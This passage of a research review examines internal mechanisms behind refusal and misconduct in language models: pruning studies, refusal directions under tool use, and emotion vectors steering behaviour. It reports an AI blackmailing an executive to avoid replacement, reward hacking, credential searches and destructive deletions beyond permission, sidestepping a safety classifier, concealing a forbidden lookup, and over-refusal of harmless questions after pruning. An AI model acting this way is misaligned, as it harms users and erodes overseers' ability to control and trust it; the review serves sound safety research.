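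For each of 11 kinds of refusal, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 sparse autoencoder features that best separated refused requests from answered ones. About 1,200 features appeared on at least one list, and roughly 880 appeared on all 11. This probably overstates the overlap, because ten of the lists drew their harmless requests from the same pool. But the results still suggest that all the kinds of refusal share a core of features, with extra ones for each kind, which would explain why their directions differ but have similar effects.

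The older account still holds up fairly well for harmful requests alone. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that the refusal directions for such requests are very similar across tasks, and that steering against a single one cut refusals from 68% to 20%. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, however, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found that removing the direction reduced refusal in three of their five models but increased it in the other two. They selected each direction with a simpler rule, and only one of the five passed the quality check that Arditi and colleagues had used, so some of the directions may have been poor choices.

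### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Removing refusal shows what a model does without its restraint. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, asked instead which weights a model needs in order to write a harmful answer. They studied chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B, and collected harmful answers from copies of these models that no longer refused. They then gave every weight *w* a score:

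score = *w* × (change in loss per unit change in *w*)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the harmful answer, so a higher loss means a less likely answer. Setting *w* to zero changes the loss by roughly minus the score. For example, suppose a weight of 0.5 has a slope of −0.2, which gives a score of −0.1. Setting the weight to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1, making the answer about 10% less likely. The weights with the most negative scores therefore contribute most to harmful answers.

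The researchers averaged the scores over 412 harmful examples and listed the weights with the most negative averages. They removed from the list any weight that also mattered for 412 ordinary instructions, then pruned the remaining weights on the list, meaning they set them to zero. The pruned weights made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

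To test whether a pruned model could still write harmful answers, the researchers disabled refusal and supplied the first words of each answer. A classifier scored the results from 0, for a refusal or a harmless reply, to 1, for a specific and fully compliant one. On requests from the collection used to find the weights to prune, pruning could lower this score by 92% to 97% while lowering the models' scores on trivia questions by no more than 10 percentage points.

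The effect was weaker on a separate collection of requests. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Pruning therefore weakened the ability but did not eliminate it. Where pruning worked, the models often produced repetitive nonsense.

Several controls suggest that these particular weights matter. Pruning the same number of random weights of similar size changed almost nothing, and pruning the next weights on the list reduced harmful answers less. When Orgad and colleagues used the same method on the weights behind trivia answers, the models lost factual knowledge and the ability to write harmful answers at about the same rate, so the method doesn't cleanly separate every ability from the rest.

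The researchers also identified weights using one kind of harm, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech, after removing requests that belonged to both. Pruning for one kind substantially reduced harmful answers of nearly every other kind. Models therefore seem to use some of the same weights to write different kinds of harmful answers. An inhibitory signal would also need to work across kinds of harm, but these weights produce harmful answers rather than inhibit them.

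### Which abilities survive

Orgad and colleagues also pruned the weights behind refusing harmful requests, explaining why they are harmful, and answering yes or no when asked to detect harm. The table shows how the models performed afterwards.

| Model and pruned ability | Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests called harmful | Harmless requests called harmless | Quality of explanations (1–5) |
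|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, none | 0.55 | 85% | 99% | 98% | 4.6 |
| Llama 8B, harmful answers | 0.04 | 99% | 100% | 68% | 4.2 |
| Llama 8B, refusal | 0.73 | 6% | 99% | 61% | 3.0 |
| Llama 8B, explanation | 0.03 | 23% | 17% | 26% | 1.2 |
| Qwen 14B, none | 0.17 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Qwen 14B, harmful answers | 0.00 | 100% | 90% | 88% | 3.9 |
| Qwen 14B, refusal | 0.78 | 4% | 63% | 100% | 3.7 |
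| Qwen 14B, explanation | 0.51 | 98% | 99% | 62% | 3.7 |
| Qwen 14B, detection | 0.07 | 81% | 0% | 100% | 4.5 |

Comparisons between rows are rough, because the researchers supplied the first words of the answer only for models that would otherwise have refused.

Both models could still explain harm reasonably well after losing most of their ability to write harmful answers. The sets of weights behind the four abilities also hardly overlapped, with any two sharing less than 3.3% of the weights in either set. So explaining harm and producing it rest on largely separate weights.

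It is much less clear that a model can lose the ability to explain harm while keeping the ability to produce it, so the evidence for a double dissociation is weak. Pruning the parts of Llama used for explanation ruined nearly everything the model wrote about harm, though the model still answered trivia questions normally. In Qwen, the same kind of pruning lowered the quality of explanations to 3.7, barely below the 3.9 measured after pruning the parts used for harmful answers.

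There is better evidence that refusing harmful requests and producing harmful content can be disabled separately, which Orgad and colleagues do call a double dissociation. A model with both sets of weights pruned often neither refused nor gave a usable answer. This doesn't fit the sceptical explanation that the two simply trade off, with a model complying more because it refuses less.

The refusal rows matter most for Hubbard's charge. Without its refusal weights, Llama refused only 6% of harmful requests, but it still recognised 99% of them as harmful and wrote passable explanations. Qwen's explanations also remained passable. A model's fluent description of harm is therefore not evidence of restraint, because the model can lose nearly all of its restraint and still describe harm fluently.

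Explaining harm and refusing to produce it aren't fully independent, however, because both models gave worse explanations after refusal was disabled. Part of the drop occurred because the models tended to answer the harmful request instead of explaining what was wrong with it. An older method that removed about 2,600 times as many weights led Qwen to write fluent explanations with absurd reasons. For example, it objected to a request about pirating software because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous. Removing so many weights may have damaged much more than refusal.

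Qwen without its detection weights denied that any request was harmful, but it still refused 81% of the harmful ones and explained them well. Pruning may only have made it tend to answer "no", but even so, its refusals didn't depend on giving the right verdict. In Chen and colleagues' workplace scenarios, by contrast, models gave the right verdict but still preferred the forbidden action.

Orgad and colleagues could reproduce the full effect of disabling refusal by changing only five to seven neighbouring layers, 11% to 16% of each model. To reproduce the full effect of disabling harmful answers, they had to change half of Llama's layers, and no range of up to half the layers was enough in either Qwen model. Models seem to write harmful text using weights spread over many layers, while a few middle layers control whether they write it.

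### Side effects and recovery

Pruning the weights behind harmful answers made the models more cautious in general. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice rose from 2% to 70%. The 14-billion-weight Qwen still answered nearly all of these questions, but it apologised first in 73% of cases. When asked to explain why a request was harmful, Qwen refused 99% of the time, up from 1%, so users would hardly ever have seen the ability behind its score of 3.9. These side effects suggest that some of the pruned weights normally suppress refusal.

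Training the pruned models on 30 harmful examples largely restored the lost ability, so the models must have kept most of the underlying knowledge. Some of their new answers had the right form but little content. When asked to develop a tool for generating fake reviews, the original Llama, given the same training, described the tool's features in detail, while the pruned Llama gave only a name and a one-sentence description.

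### The gate before and after safety training

Orgad and colleagues also compared models with different amounts of training, measuring how far pruning could reduce harmful answers without lowering scores on trivia questions by more than 5 percentage points. Within that limit, pruning reduced harmful answers by 48% in Llama 3.1 8B after pretraining alone and by 92% in the chat version. The reduction was already about 93% in the pretrained Qwen models, but they also refused 40% to 48% of harmful requests before pruning, so their training data probably contained examples of refusal.

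OLMo 3 7B allows a finer comparison, because its developers released versions from each stage of training. The figure rose from 37% for the earliest version to 82% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and to 98% after preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. With refusal disabled, and a looser limit of 10 points, the figure was only 39% after supervised fine-tuning but 94% after preference training. Supervised fine-tuning seems to have mainly built the gate, while preference training seems to have also separated the weights behind harmful answers from the rest.

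Hubbard says that the later stages of training cut a link between harm and restraint. In OLMo, those stages instead coincided with more refusal and a clearer separation between harmful and ordinary text. The stages differ in data, amount of training and method, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these caused the change. Mistral 7B, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, provides a partial check. With refusal disabled, its figure was only 12%, so learning to follow instructions doesn't seem to be enough.

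### Whether the gate restrains an agent's actions

These experiments all tested whether models would write harmful text, but an agent can also do harm through tool calls. Gupta and colleagues gave five models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first as plain chat and then with tools available. They counted a tool call as unsafe if it took an action on a fixed list, such as requesting protected patient data or skipping a required approval. Of the requests each model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe call when the model had tools.

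Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figure is less reassuring than it seems. The versions with tools also named specific tools in the request, so the wording may explain some of the difference.

The refusal direction explains part of this failure. Its reading fell in four of the five models when tools were available, and low readings predicted unsafe calls fairly well. When a safe case was paired with an unsafe one, the safe case had the higher reading 76% to 86% of the time. But restoring the reading to its level in chat prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in most models, and the prevented calls were usually cases where the model stopped calling tools altogether. Steering hard enough to prevent nearly all unsafe calls also suppressed harmless ones or degraded the output. The refusal direction therefore has poor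 specificity as a control on actions.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of harmful requests in chat but only 10% when the prompt supplied the relevant tools and told it to act. The models tested still represented the requests as harmful but needed a much higher harm reading before they refused, which suggests that the gate is still there but harder to trigger. If a reading of 0.4 were enough in chat and 0.7 with tools (invented numbers), a request at 0.6 would get a refusal in chat and a tool call when tools were supplied.

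In these cases the user asked for something harmful. The nearest evidence on harm that nobody requested comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad advice starts to misbehave on unrelated topics. In one example, a model trained on risky financial advice suggested illegal street racing to a bored user. Pruning the weights behind harmful answers before this training only occasionally reduced the misbehaviour. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, argued that one mechanism explained both harmful answers to requests and emergent misalignment, but the current version treats them as distinct.

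This is another reason to doubt that a mechanism found with harmful requests will also apply to an agent's own plans, as in the disk-space example. That agent begins a new turn after each command's output, so the gate may be able to respond each time. But if the agent starts a turn by listing large folders and decides partway through that turn to delete `photos_backup`, a check at the start of the turn would come too early. The gate could help only if it also responded to what the agent was writing, in which case the refusal reading should rise before the agent completes the delete command.

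## Emotion representations and their effect on misconduct

Emotions, like refusal, could restrain an agent. In people, fear, guilt and unease can inhibit behaviour, and Blair's theory depends on an unpleasant response of this kind. Sofroniew and colleagues found representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that change the model's preferences and how often it blackmails or cheats. However, most of their results on misconduct concern states that make misconduct more likely, rather than states that inhibit it.

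### Making and checking the vectors

The vectors come from short stories about 171 emotions, such as "happy", "desperate" and "guilty". Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 205,200 in all. The researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onward, because the emotion might not be apparent before then.

The average for the guilty stories reflects many properties besides guilt, such as being a short story in English. The other stories share those properties, so subtracting the average across all emotions removes most of them.

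Using the same story topics for every emotion helps keep the topics out of the emotion vectors. If only the guilty stories were about forgotten birthdays, the guilt vector would partly represent birthdays.

Some unrelated variation remained. To remove it, the researchers ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and found the directions in which its activations varied most, taking enough of them to account for half the variation. These differences presumably have little to do with emotion, so the researchers removed them from every emotion vector *v*. For a neutral direction *u* with length 1, the calculation is:

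new *v* = *v* − (*v* · *u*)*u*

For example, if *v* is (3, 4) and the neutral dialogues vary along (1, 0), the new vector is (0, 4). The study's main findings also held without this step.

Sofroniew and colleagues checked the vectors in several ways. They multiplied the vectors by the model's last set of weights to see which tokens each vector makes more likely. For "guilty", these included "conscience", "shame" and "blamed". The vectors also responded to prompts that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user who had forgotten their mother's birthday.

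The Tylenol test described earlier is more convincing because only the dose changed, from 500 to 16,000 milligrams according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. In readings taken just before the model's answer, "afraid" rose and "calm" fell as the dose became dangerous.

In another version, the user feels great, says the pain has gone and asks for help getting more. The researchers compared doses of 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams. Early layers showed no clear difference at the number itself, but in later layers the "terrified" reading was higher for the larger dose. The user was cheerful in both cases, so the reading seems to reflect the model's assessment of the danger rather than the user's mood. This is good evidence that the model represents danger, but the user had already taken the drug and the model was not about to do anything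 harmful itself.

Similar vectors exist in other models. In Sonnet 4.5, the dimension along which the emotion vectors vary most correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) found a correlation of 0.72 in Gemma 2 27B, a model with no assistant training. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller open models.

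These correlations show little about what the vectors do. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.48 even in Gemma's token embeddings, the numbers that represent tokens before any layer processes them. Hollowell also found that, in ordinary text, the readings of 53% of the vectors peaked on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a word such as "the", although the surrounding passage usually had the right emotional content. A reading at one token of a delete command could therefore mislead, and an average over the whole command would probably be safer.

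### The preference experiment

To test whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities in eight categories, including helpful, neutral, aversive and unsafe ones. They asked the model which of two activities it would prefer, (A) or (B), for every pair in both orders, making 4,032 questions. They began the model's answer for it with an opening bracket, then compared its scores for "A" and "B" as the next token.

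They turned the answers into Elo scores. In the standard Elo formula, an option that scores *d* points more than another has this chance of being chosen:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. By this formula, the model would choose helping with the fraud over formatting the data about 1% of the time.

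Next, the researchers asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors on the words describing it. Activities with higher "blissful" readings tended to have higher Elo scores, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation for "hostile" was −0.74.

Finally, they split the activities into two halves and steered the model on only one half. Whenever an activity from that half appeared as option (A) or (B), they added an emotion vector to the model's activations at the words describing it. They did this separately with each of 35 vectors and recalculated the Elo scores. As noted earlier, "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. If the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, these changes would raise the chance of choosing the steered one to 77% or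 lower it to 15%.

Across the 35 vectors, those that better predicted the model's preferences before steering also tended to change them more when used for steering, and in the expected direction (correlation 0.85).

This looks like an evaluation that influences choice. The state arises as the model reads an option, it predicts how the model will rank that option, and changing the state changes the ranking. The state is also tied to one option, because the researchers added the vector only at that option's words. An inhibitory signal would need to be tied to the harmful action in the same way.

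But choosing between descriptions is different from stopping an action. The model had to pick A or B, so it couldn't show restraint by rejecting both. It also had no task that favoured the worse option, whereas an agent that is low on disk space has a reason to delete the backups. In Chen and colleagues' workplace scenarios, the directions that controlled a model's verdicts on actions had little effect on which action it preferred. Directions that control stated preferences could likewise have little effect on what a model does.

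A model can also give an activity a low preference score without representing it as harmful. Hong's *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, which ranked merely aversive activities about as low as unsafe ones (averages of 707 and 726 points). A state that tracks this ranking might fail the test of specificity, because it could make an agent avoid dull work as much as harmful work.

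The steering result didn't replicate well in Llama either. The emotion readings predicted preferences about as well as in Claude, with a correlation of −0.71 for "hostile". But steering had tiny effects in the wrong direction, with "content" lowering scores by 4.6 points and "hostile" raising them by 0.7. Hong suggests that positive emotions made Llama reject unsafe activities more strongly, which outweighed the gains for helpful ones. The results may also differ because Hong steered at a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, while Sofroniew and colleagues steered across a range of middle layers.

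### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The steering experiments on misconduct more closely resemble an agent's situation. Sofroniew and colleagues tested an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the one described earlier, in which an email assistant facing replacement learns of an executive's affair. That version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The released version rarely does this.

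The "desperate" reading rose when the model read the executive's pleas to keep the affair quiet. It rose again when the model reasoned about its own situation, with "only 7 minutes" remaining, and decided on blackmail. Blackmail became more common when the researchers steered with "desperate" and less common when they steered with "calm". When they subtracted "calm", the model sometimes wrote in capitals that it had to choose between blackmail and death.

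Strengthening the "desperate" vector makes the model misbehave more often, which meets part of the causation test. But the vector doesn't fit the definition of an inhibitory signal, because it encourages harmful actions and there is no sign that it marks them as harmful. In the earlier example with invented numbers, it would resemble the 5 points in favour of deleting the backups rather than the 3 points against. "Calm" reduces blackmail, but it may do so by making the model less inclined to act, without any assessment of the harm to the executive.

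"Nervous" is a better candidate for an inhibitory signal. Sofroniew and colleagues report that reducing it made blackmail more common, as would happen if it normally inhibits blackmail. Similarly, Geurts and colleagues found that unpleasant cues inhibit actions less in violent offenders with psychopathic tendencies than in other people. However, nervousness could reflect the risk that the plan will fail or be discovered. To separate these from concern about harm, researchers could vary the damage to the victim while keeping the chance of getting caught the same.

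A moderate increase in anger made blackmail more common, but with a large increase the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. The blackmail rate would then fall even though the model was still harming the executive, so someone who measured only blackmail could mistake the effect of strong anger for restraint.

The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, such as adding a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Models sometimes respond by reward hacking, which means passing the tests without solving the problem. In one run, the "desperate" reading rose with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once its shortcut passed the tests. Steering with "desperate" increased reward hacking, and steering with "calm" reduced it.

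Subtracting "calm" increased cheating about as much as adding "desperate", but the model wrote differently in each case. With less "calm", it wrote outbursts in capitals and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. With more "desperate", its reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. A model's tone can therefore be a poor guide to the state influencing it. For example, a calm log from the Replit agent wouldn't have ruled out a state like panic.

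Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors affect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the result as a link between sycophancy and positive vectors such as "loving", "happy" and "calm". If so, making a model calmer might reduce blackmail but increase sycophancy.

Two attempts to repeat the blackmail result on open models gave effects of very different sizes. *Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State* steered Gemma 3 12B with a direction computed from 20 pairs of sentences, each pair describing the same situation once desperately and once calmly. The model blackmailed the executive in 67% of runs without steering, 13% when steered towards calm and 80% when steered towards desperation. These percentages imply 15 runs per condition, so steering towards calm reduced blackmail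 from 10 runs to 2, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Steering towards desperation increased it only from 10 runs to 12, which could easily be chance.

The model still wrote sensibly in all the runs behind the 13% figure. Doubling the steering towards calm stopped the blackmail, and 73% of the outputs still made sense, while equally strong steering in random directions made every output nonsense. So the effect of calm isn't just general disruption, although the experiment didn't test random directions at the lower strength.

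The same experiment found a direction that distinguished runs in which Gemma was about to blackmail the executive from runs in which it was about to hold back. It did so moderately well (0.74, where 0.5 is guessing), but only at the end of the model's reasoning. Steering against this direction lowered blackmail only to between 53% and 60%, a drop that could be due to chance. Removing it lowered blackmail to 0%, but only because the model then produced gibberish. The direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with the desperation direction, so it is odd that only the desperation direction worked for steering. This may be because the experiment used the two at different layers and strengths.

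*Gemotions*, a replication on Gemma 4 31B with 100 runs per condition, found much smaller effects. The blackmail rate was 86% without steering, 82% with added calm, 89% with added desperation and 91% with calm subtracted. All the changes are in the expected direction, but even the difference between the highest and lowest rates falls just short of statistical significance. Because the rate without steering was already high, increases look smaller in percentage points. In a logistic model, an effect that raises the rate from 86% to 91% would raise a rate of 22% to about 32%.

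Steering with emotion vectors can clearly change what models write. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports effects at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion weights. It is less clear whether the vectors represent emotions. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that they may only reflect the kind of situation the model is in. The best evidence for large effects on misconduct comes from Sonnet 4.5 and the small experiment on Gemma 3.

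### Guilt after the apology

Guilt seems the most natural candidate for an inhibitory signal, because people feel it about harm they themselves have caused. Sofroniew and colleagues summarise blackmail results for desperation, calm, anger and nervousness, but not for guilt. The "guilty" vector shows that Sonnet 4.5 represents the concept, which isn't surprising, since the model can write convincingly about a guilty character.

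The vectors also differ from lasting guilt in that they track whichever emotion is relevant at each point in the text, as Sofroniew and colleagues found. They mostly reflect the user's emotion on the user's words and the assistant's emotion on the model's words. If the model writes a story, they follow the characters' emotions and may return to the assistant's afterwards.

The researchers tested this with eight prompts in which the user's mood differed from the mood of a suitable reply. In one, the user had just put their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The researchers compared the readings at the end of the user's message with those at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two sets were nearly unrelated (correlation 0.11). The readings at the colon predicted the emotions in the reply better (correlation 0.87) than those at the end of the message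 did (0.59).

Earlier events can still affect later readings. In another test, a user wrote that their marriage had been going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, a small difference in the "happy" reading persisted through the description of the party and became much larger just before the reply. The model seems to retrieve the emotional context when it is relevant, without keeping the reading high throughout.

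Hollowell describes a failed attempt by Sofroniew and colleagues to train a probe to detect a character's chronic emotional state. The probe's strongest readings fell on passages with little emotional content, and its readings on ordinary documents were very low. The researchers concluded that it had learned peculiarities of its training examples. This failure is only weak evidence against a lasting emotional state, which might take a form that this kind of probe can't detect.

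A person who feels guilty about destroying a colleague's work may still be more careful the day after apologising. In a model, the "guilty" reading could be high throughout the apology and low again by the time it writes its next delete command. In that case, even a genuine guilt-like state during the apology would do little to prevent a second deletion. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" reading returned to normal once the model went back to routine emails, so at least one emotion vector does fade this quickly.

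The earlier state could still have an effect while the apology stays in the context, but only if the model uses that state when choosing its next command. A high reading during the apology doesn't show that the state is present at the next risky command or that it affects the choice, so researchers should test for both.

A reading on the "guilty" vector also doesn't show whose guilt the model represents. The vector comes from stories about fictional people, and it responds to a user who forgot a birthday. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that evidence for an agent's own emotion would need some structure that tracks the system's own history. For guilt, that would mean a state that depends on whether the agent or someone else in the text did the harm.

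Some models have directions that distinguish harm to themselves from harm to others. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, computed a "pain" direction in 25 open models from sentences about physical pain, grief, humiliation, repeated failure and being forced to act against one's values. It responded when a conversation directed harm at the model but not when a user described their own suffering, while directions for fear and negative emotion showed the opposite pattern. The finding is about harm to the model, so it doesn't show that models track harm they cause.

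The same researchers also found that the direction can increase harmful choices, so guilt-like states do not necessarily restrain a model. The direction makes words such as "guilt", "shame" and "worthless" more likely. After steering or fine-tuning towards it, Qwen 2.5 models pressed buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% before. Random directions and a fear direction had much weaker effects. Steering barely changed the 32-billion-weight model's accuracy on factual questions, so general confusion is an unlikely explanation.

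Tagliabue and colleagues interpret this mainly as a disruption of the models' usual avoidance of harm. But when the steered 32-billion-weight model had to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. If steering had only removed the avoidance of harm, the model should have chosen each about half the time. The steering seems to have made the model prefer harm, perhaps because it was continuing the text as a character who feels worthless and lashes out. The researchers added the direction regardless of what the model was considering, whereas in Blair's theory the unpleasant response becomes associated with the harmful act.

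## Internal activity while agents break rules or destroy data

In the steering experiments on emotions, researchers added a state to a model and observed its behaviour. Studying an agent that misbehaves without steering is a more direct test, because any harm signal it has should arise on its own. Researchers need the model's weights and enough examples of real misconduct to look for this signal, and few organisations outside the AI companies have both.

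Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model's internal activity while it broke rules, and what changed when researchers steered it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, which came before Mythos 5, only to selected partners, largely because it was so good at hacking.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model in February 2026 and noticed a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation on a server, and it shut down everyone's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. Nearly all the incidents involved early versions, as do the analyses of activations described here. Anthropic adjusted the training and has not seen misconduct as severe from the final version, though it still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. The final version may therefore work somewhat differently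 inside from the versions analysed.

### What was active during the misconduct

The researchers used an SAE for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and emotion vectors made from stories, as was done for Sonnet 4.5. They computed persona vectors, which represent traits such as caution, by comparing the model's activations under prompts that told it to adopt different personalities. They also trained an earlier version of the model as an activation verbalizer, which describes the activations at a single token in words. These descriptions can include made-up details, so Anthropic treats a concept as well supported only if it recurs in them, especially across several tokens.

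In a case similar to the disk-space example, the model had to make a code change during training that involved deleting files. Because of a bug, it had no tool for deleting them, so it decided to empty them instead. While it considered this plan, a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active.

Emptying the files did no obvious harm, since the task was to get rid of them. The feature may have been responding to a restriction that the missing tool seemed to imply, although nobody had intended one. If so, the feature's activity depends on how the model interprets its situation, and that interpretation can be wrong. The model still emptied the files, so whatever the feature represents wasn't enough to stop it.

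The emptied files were a valid solution to the task. Anthropic worries that training on such episodes could teach a model to ignore restrictions even when it represents doing so as morally wrong. If this happened often, later training could in this way remove the link between harm and restraint, as Hubbard alleges.

The way Anthropic found this case limits what we can conclude from it. Researchers sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which a chosen feature peaked above the 99th percentile of a comparison set. They dropped groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, then read the most worrying of the rest. Suppose they had sampled a million transcripts, and 2% contained a dubious shortcut. Even if the "guilt" feature were unrelated to misconduct, it would pass the threshold in about 1% of those, or 200 transcripts. Coincidence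 is less likely here because the feature became active as the model considered the shortcut. But this kind of search can't show how often the feature is active when the model breaks a rule or when it behaves well.

The search for credentials began after a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model had no signing credentials and said so, but the user objected that it had managed before. The model then looked for credentials in places that nobody had offered it, ending with the memory of another running program. A feature for security risks and data leaks became active early in the search and grew stronger later. Another, for unsafe and risky code, peaked when the model proposed its most intrusive tools. The verbalizer's descriptions included "longshot" and "risky".

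Anthropic interprets this as awareness that the actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary, but finds no clear evidence that the model knew they were wrong. Features for persisting after failure and for trying a fallback were also active, and a feature that responds to words like "jackpot" grew stronger as the search made progress. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to achieve the user's goals outweighed its assessment of the risk, which would be the outweighed signal proposed earlier as one explanation of Mythos 5's attack. The active features are consistent with this speculation, but a persistence feature would presumably be active in any log full of failed attempts, even if the agent was doing nothing harmful.

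Another session shows why a feature's label can mislead. A safety classifier, a separate program that screens the model's actions, stopped the model from writing a script that would skip permission checks. The model agreed with the block, then wrote a version with a gap and a comment telling the user to fill it with the setting that skips the checks. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote this, although the text mentioned none of them. But the verbalizer described the model as regarding the workaround as legitimate, because it left the decision to the user. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The classifier blocked the second version too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

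In rare cases, the model also hid what it had done. In one task, it was told not to read database records that contained the answer. While working on an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted the figure without disclosing how it had found it, and widened the margin of error so that the answer wouldn't look suspiciously exact.

No worrying feature was active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it came across the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. Features for avoiding suspicion were active when the model chose the margin of error. This case is more informative than the others because the features were active only during the misconduct, not during the innocent mistake that preceded it.

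The model also seems to have used its knowledge of the rule to hide the breach. An internal state that marks an action as forbidden can apparently contribute to concealment as well as restraint, so a high reading of that state alone doesn't show that a model is about to refrain from the action. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, and none from the final version of the model.

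### Steering just before a destructive action

To find out which internal states affect behaviour, the researchers collected real coding transcripts in which the model had done something hard to reverse without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete or altering a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. They cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there under different kinds of steering. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed Mythos 5's attack in a similar way, but changed the text rather than the activations.

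From the point of the cut, the model could act immediately or write out its reasoning first. It was generally less likely to take destructive actions when it reasoned first, apparently because reasoning drew its attention to the risks. Steering it towards positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it reason less often and act destructively more often. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia, or with persona vectors such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical", had the opposite effect.

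Anthropic calls the effect of emotion vectors somewhat unexpected and compares it with how people in a bad mood tend to ruminate and feel less able to act. On this view, positive vectors push the model towards acting immediately and negative ones towards stopping to think.

These vectors could reduce destructive actions just by making the model reason more often before it acts, even if they don't represent harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model acts destructively in 40% of runs when it doesn't reason first and in 10% when it does. If it reasons first in 20% of runs, the overall rate is 34%. Steering that raises this share to 60% would lower the rate to 22%, even if it had no other effect. A "perfectionist" vector could easily work this way. Any harm signal would then arise during the reasoning.

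This kind of steering may also do poorly on the specificity test, since an agent that stops to think more often will presumably do so before harmless commands too. Anthropic reports how steering changed the rates of reasoning and destructive actions, but not whether it made the model less likely to finish ordinary work. A short pause before each command might still be worthwhile.

The pattern also appeared without steering. The steps before a destructive action were compared with the steps before a harmless pause for reasoning in otherwise similar transcripts. On average, the positive emotion vectors were higher before the destructive action, and the negative and rigour-related ones were lower. But the destructive runs also lacked the pause, so a state that only made the model less likely to pause would produce the same difference.

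These results seem to conflict with those from Sonnet 4.5, where steering towards "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating. The two sets of results come from different models and involve different kinds of misconduct. In the blackmail and cheating tests, the model was under heavy pressure and often reasoned at length, so steering it towards calm could help. An agent that deletes the wrong folder during routine work may not have considered the risk, in which case making it more relaxed would make such deletions more likely. If this is right, no single emotion can be a general inhibitory signal, because the same emotion discourages some kinds of misconduct and encourages others.

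The Replit agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking", but in Mythos Preview, frustration and paranoia led to more thinking and less destruction. Replit's agent ran on an older model, so these results don't refute its explanation, but they are another reason to doubt that the emotions an agent describes in an apology caused the damage.

The steering results offer some support for the idea that a model judges harm only when something prompts it to. A pause for reasoning would then prompt that judgement, as a question from the user does. However, features for risk were already active during the search for credentials, before anyone had mentioned risk. Perhaps the model represents a risk as it works, but this has little influence on its next actions until it reasons about the risk.

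Thinking doesn't always help, though, since Mythos 5 used its reasoning in the UK AISI replays to argue that the maintainer wasn't real.

### A feature that both suggests and restrains

The experiment closest to the test of causation used the "unsafe and risky code" feature from the search for credentials. The researchers replayed that transcript while strengthening or weakening the feature. Moderate strengthening often made the model stop, call the task unsafe and refuse to go on, although one might expect a stronger feature for unsafe code to produce more of it. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but the model didn't refuse. It didn't consider looking in the other program's memory, and tried to finish the task by ordinary means.

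Anthropic repeatedly found that strengthening features for rule-breaking or deceptive actions suppressed the misconduct. In some other settings, moderate strengthening first made the misconduct more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths. The suppression often began well below the strengths at which the model's writing breaks down, so general disruption does not explain it well.

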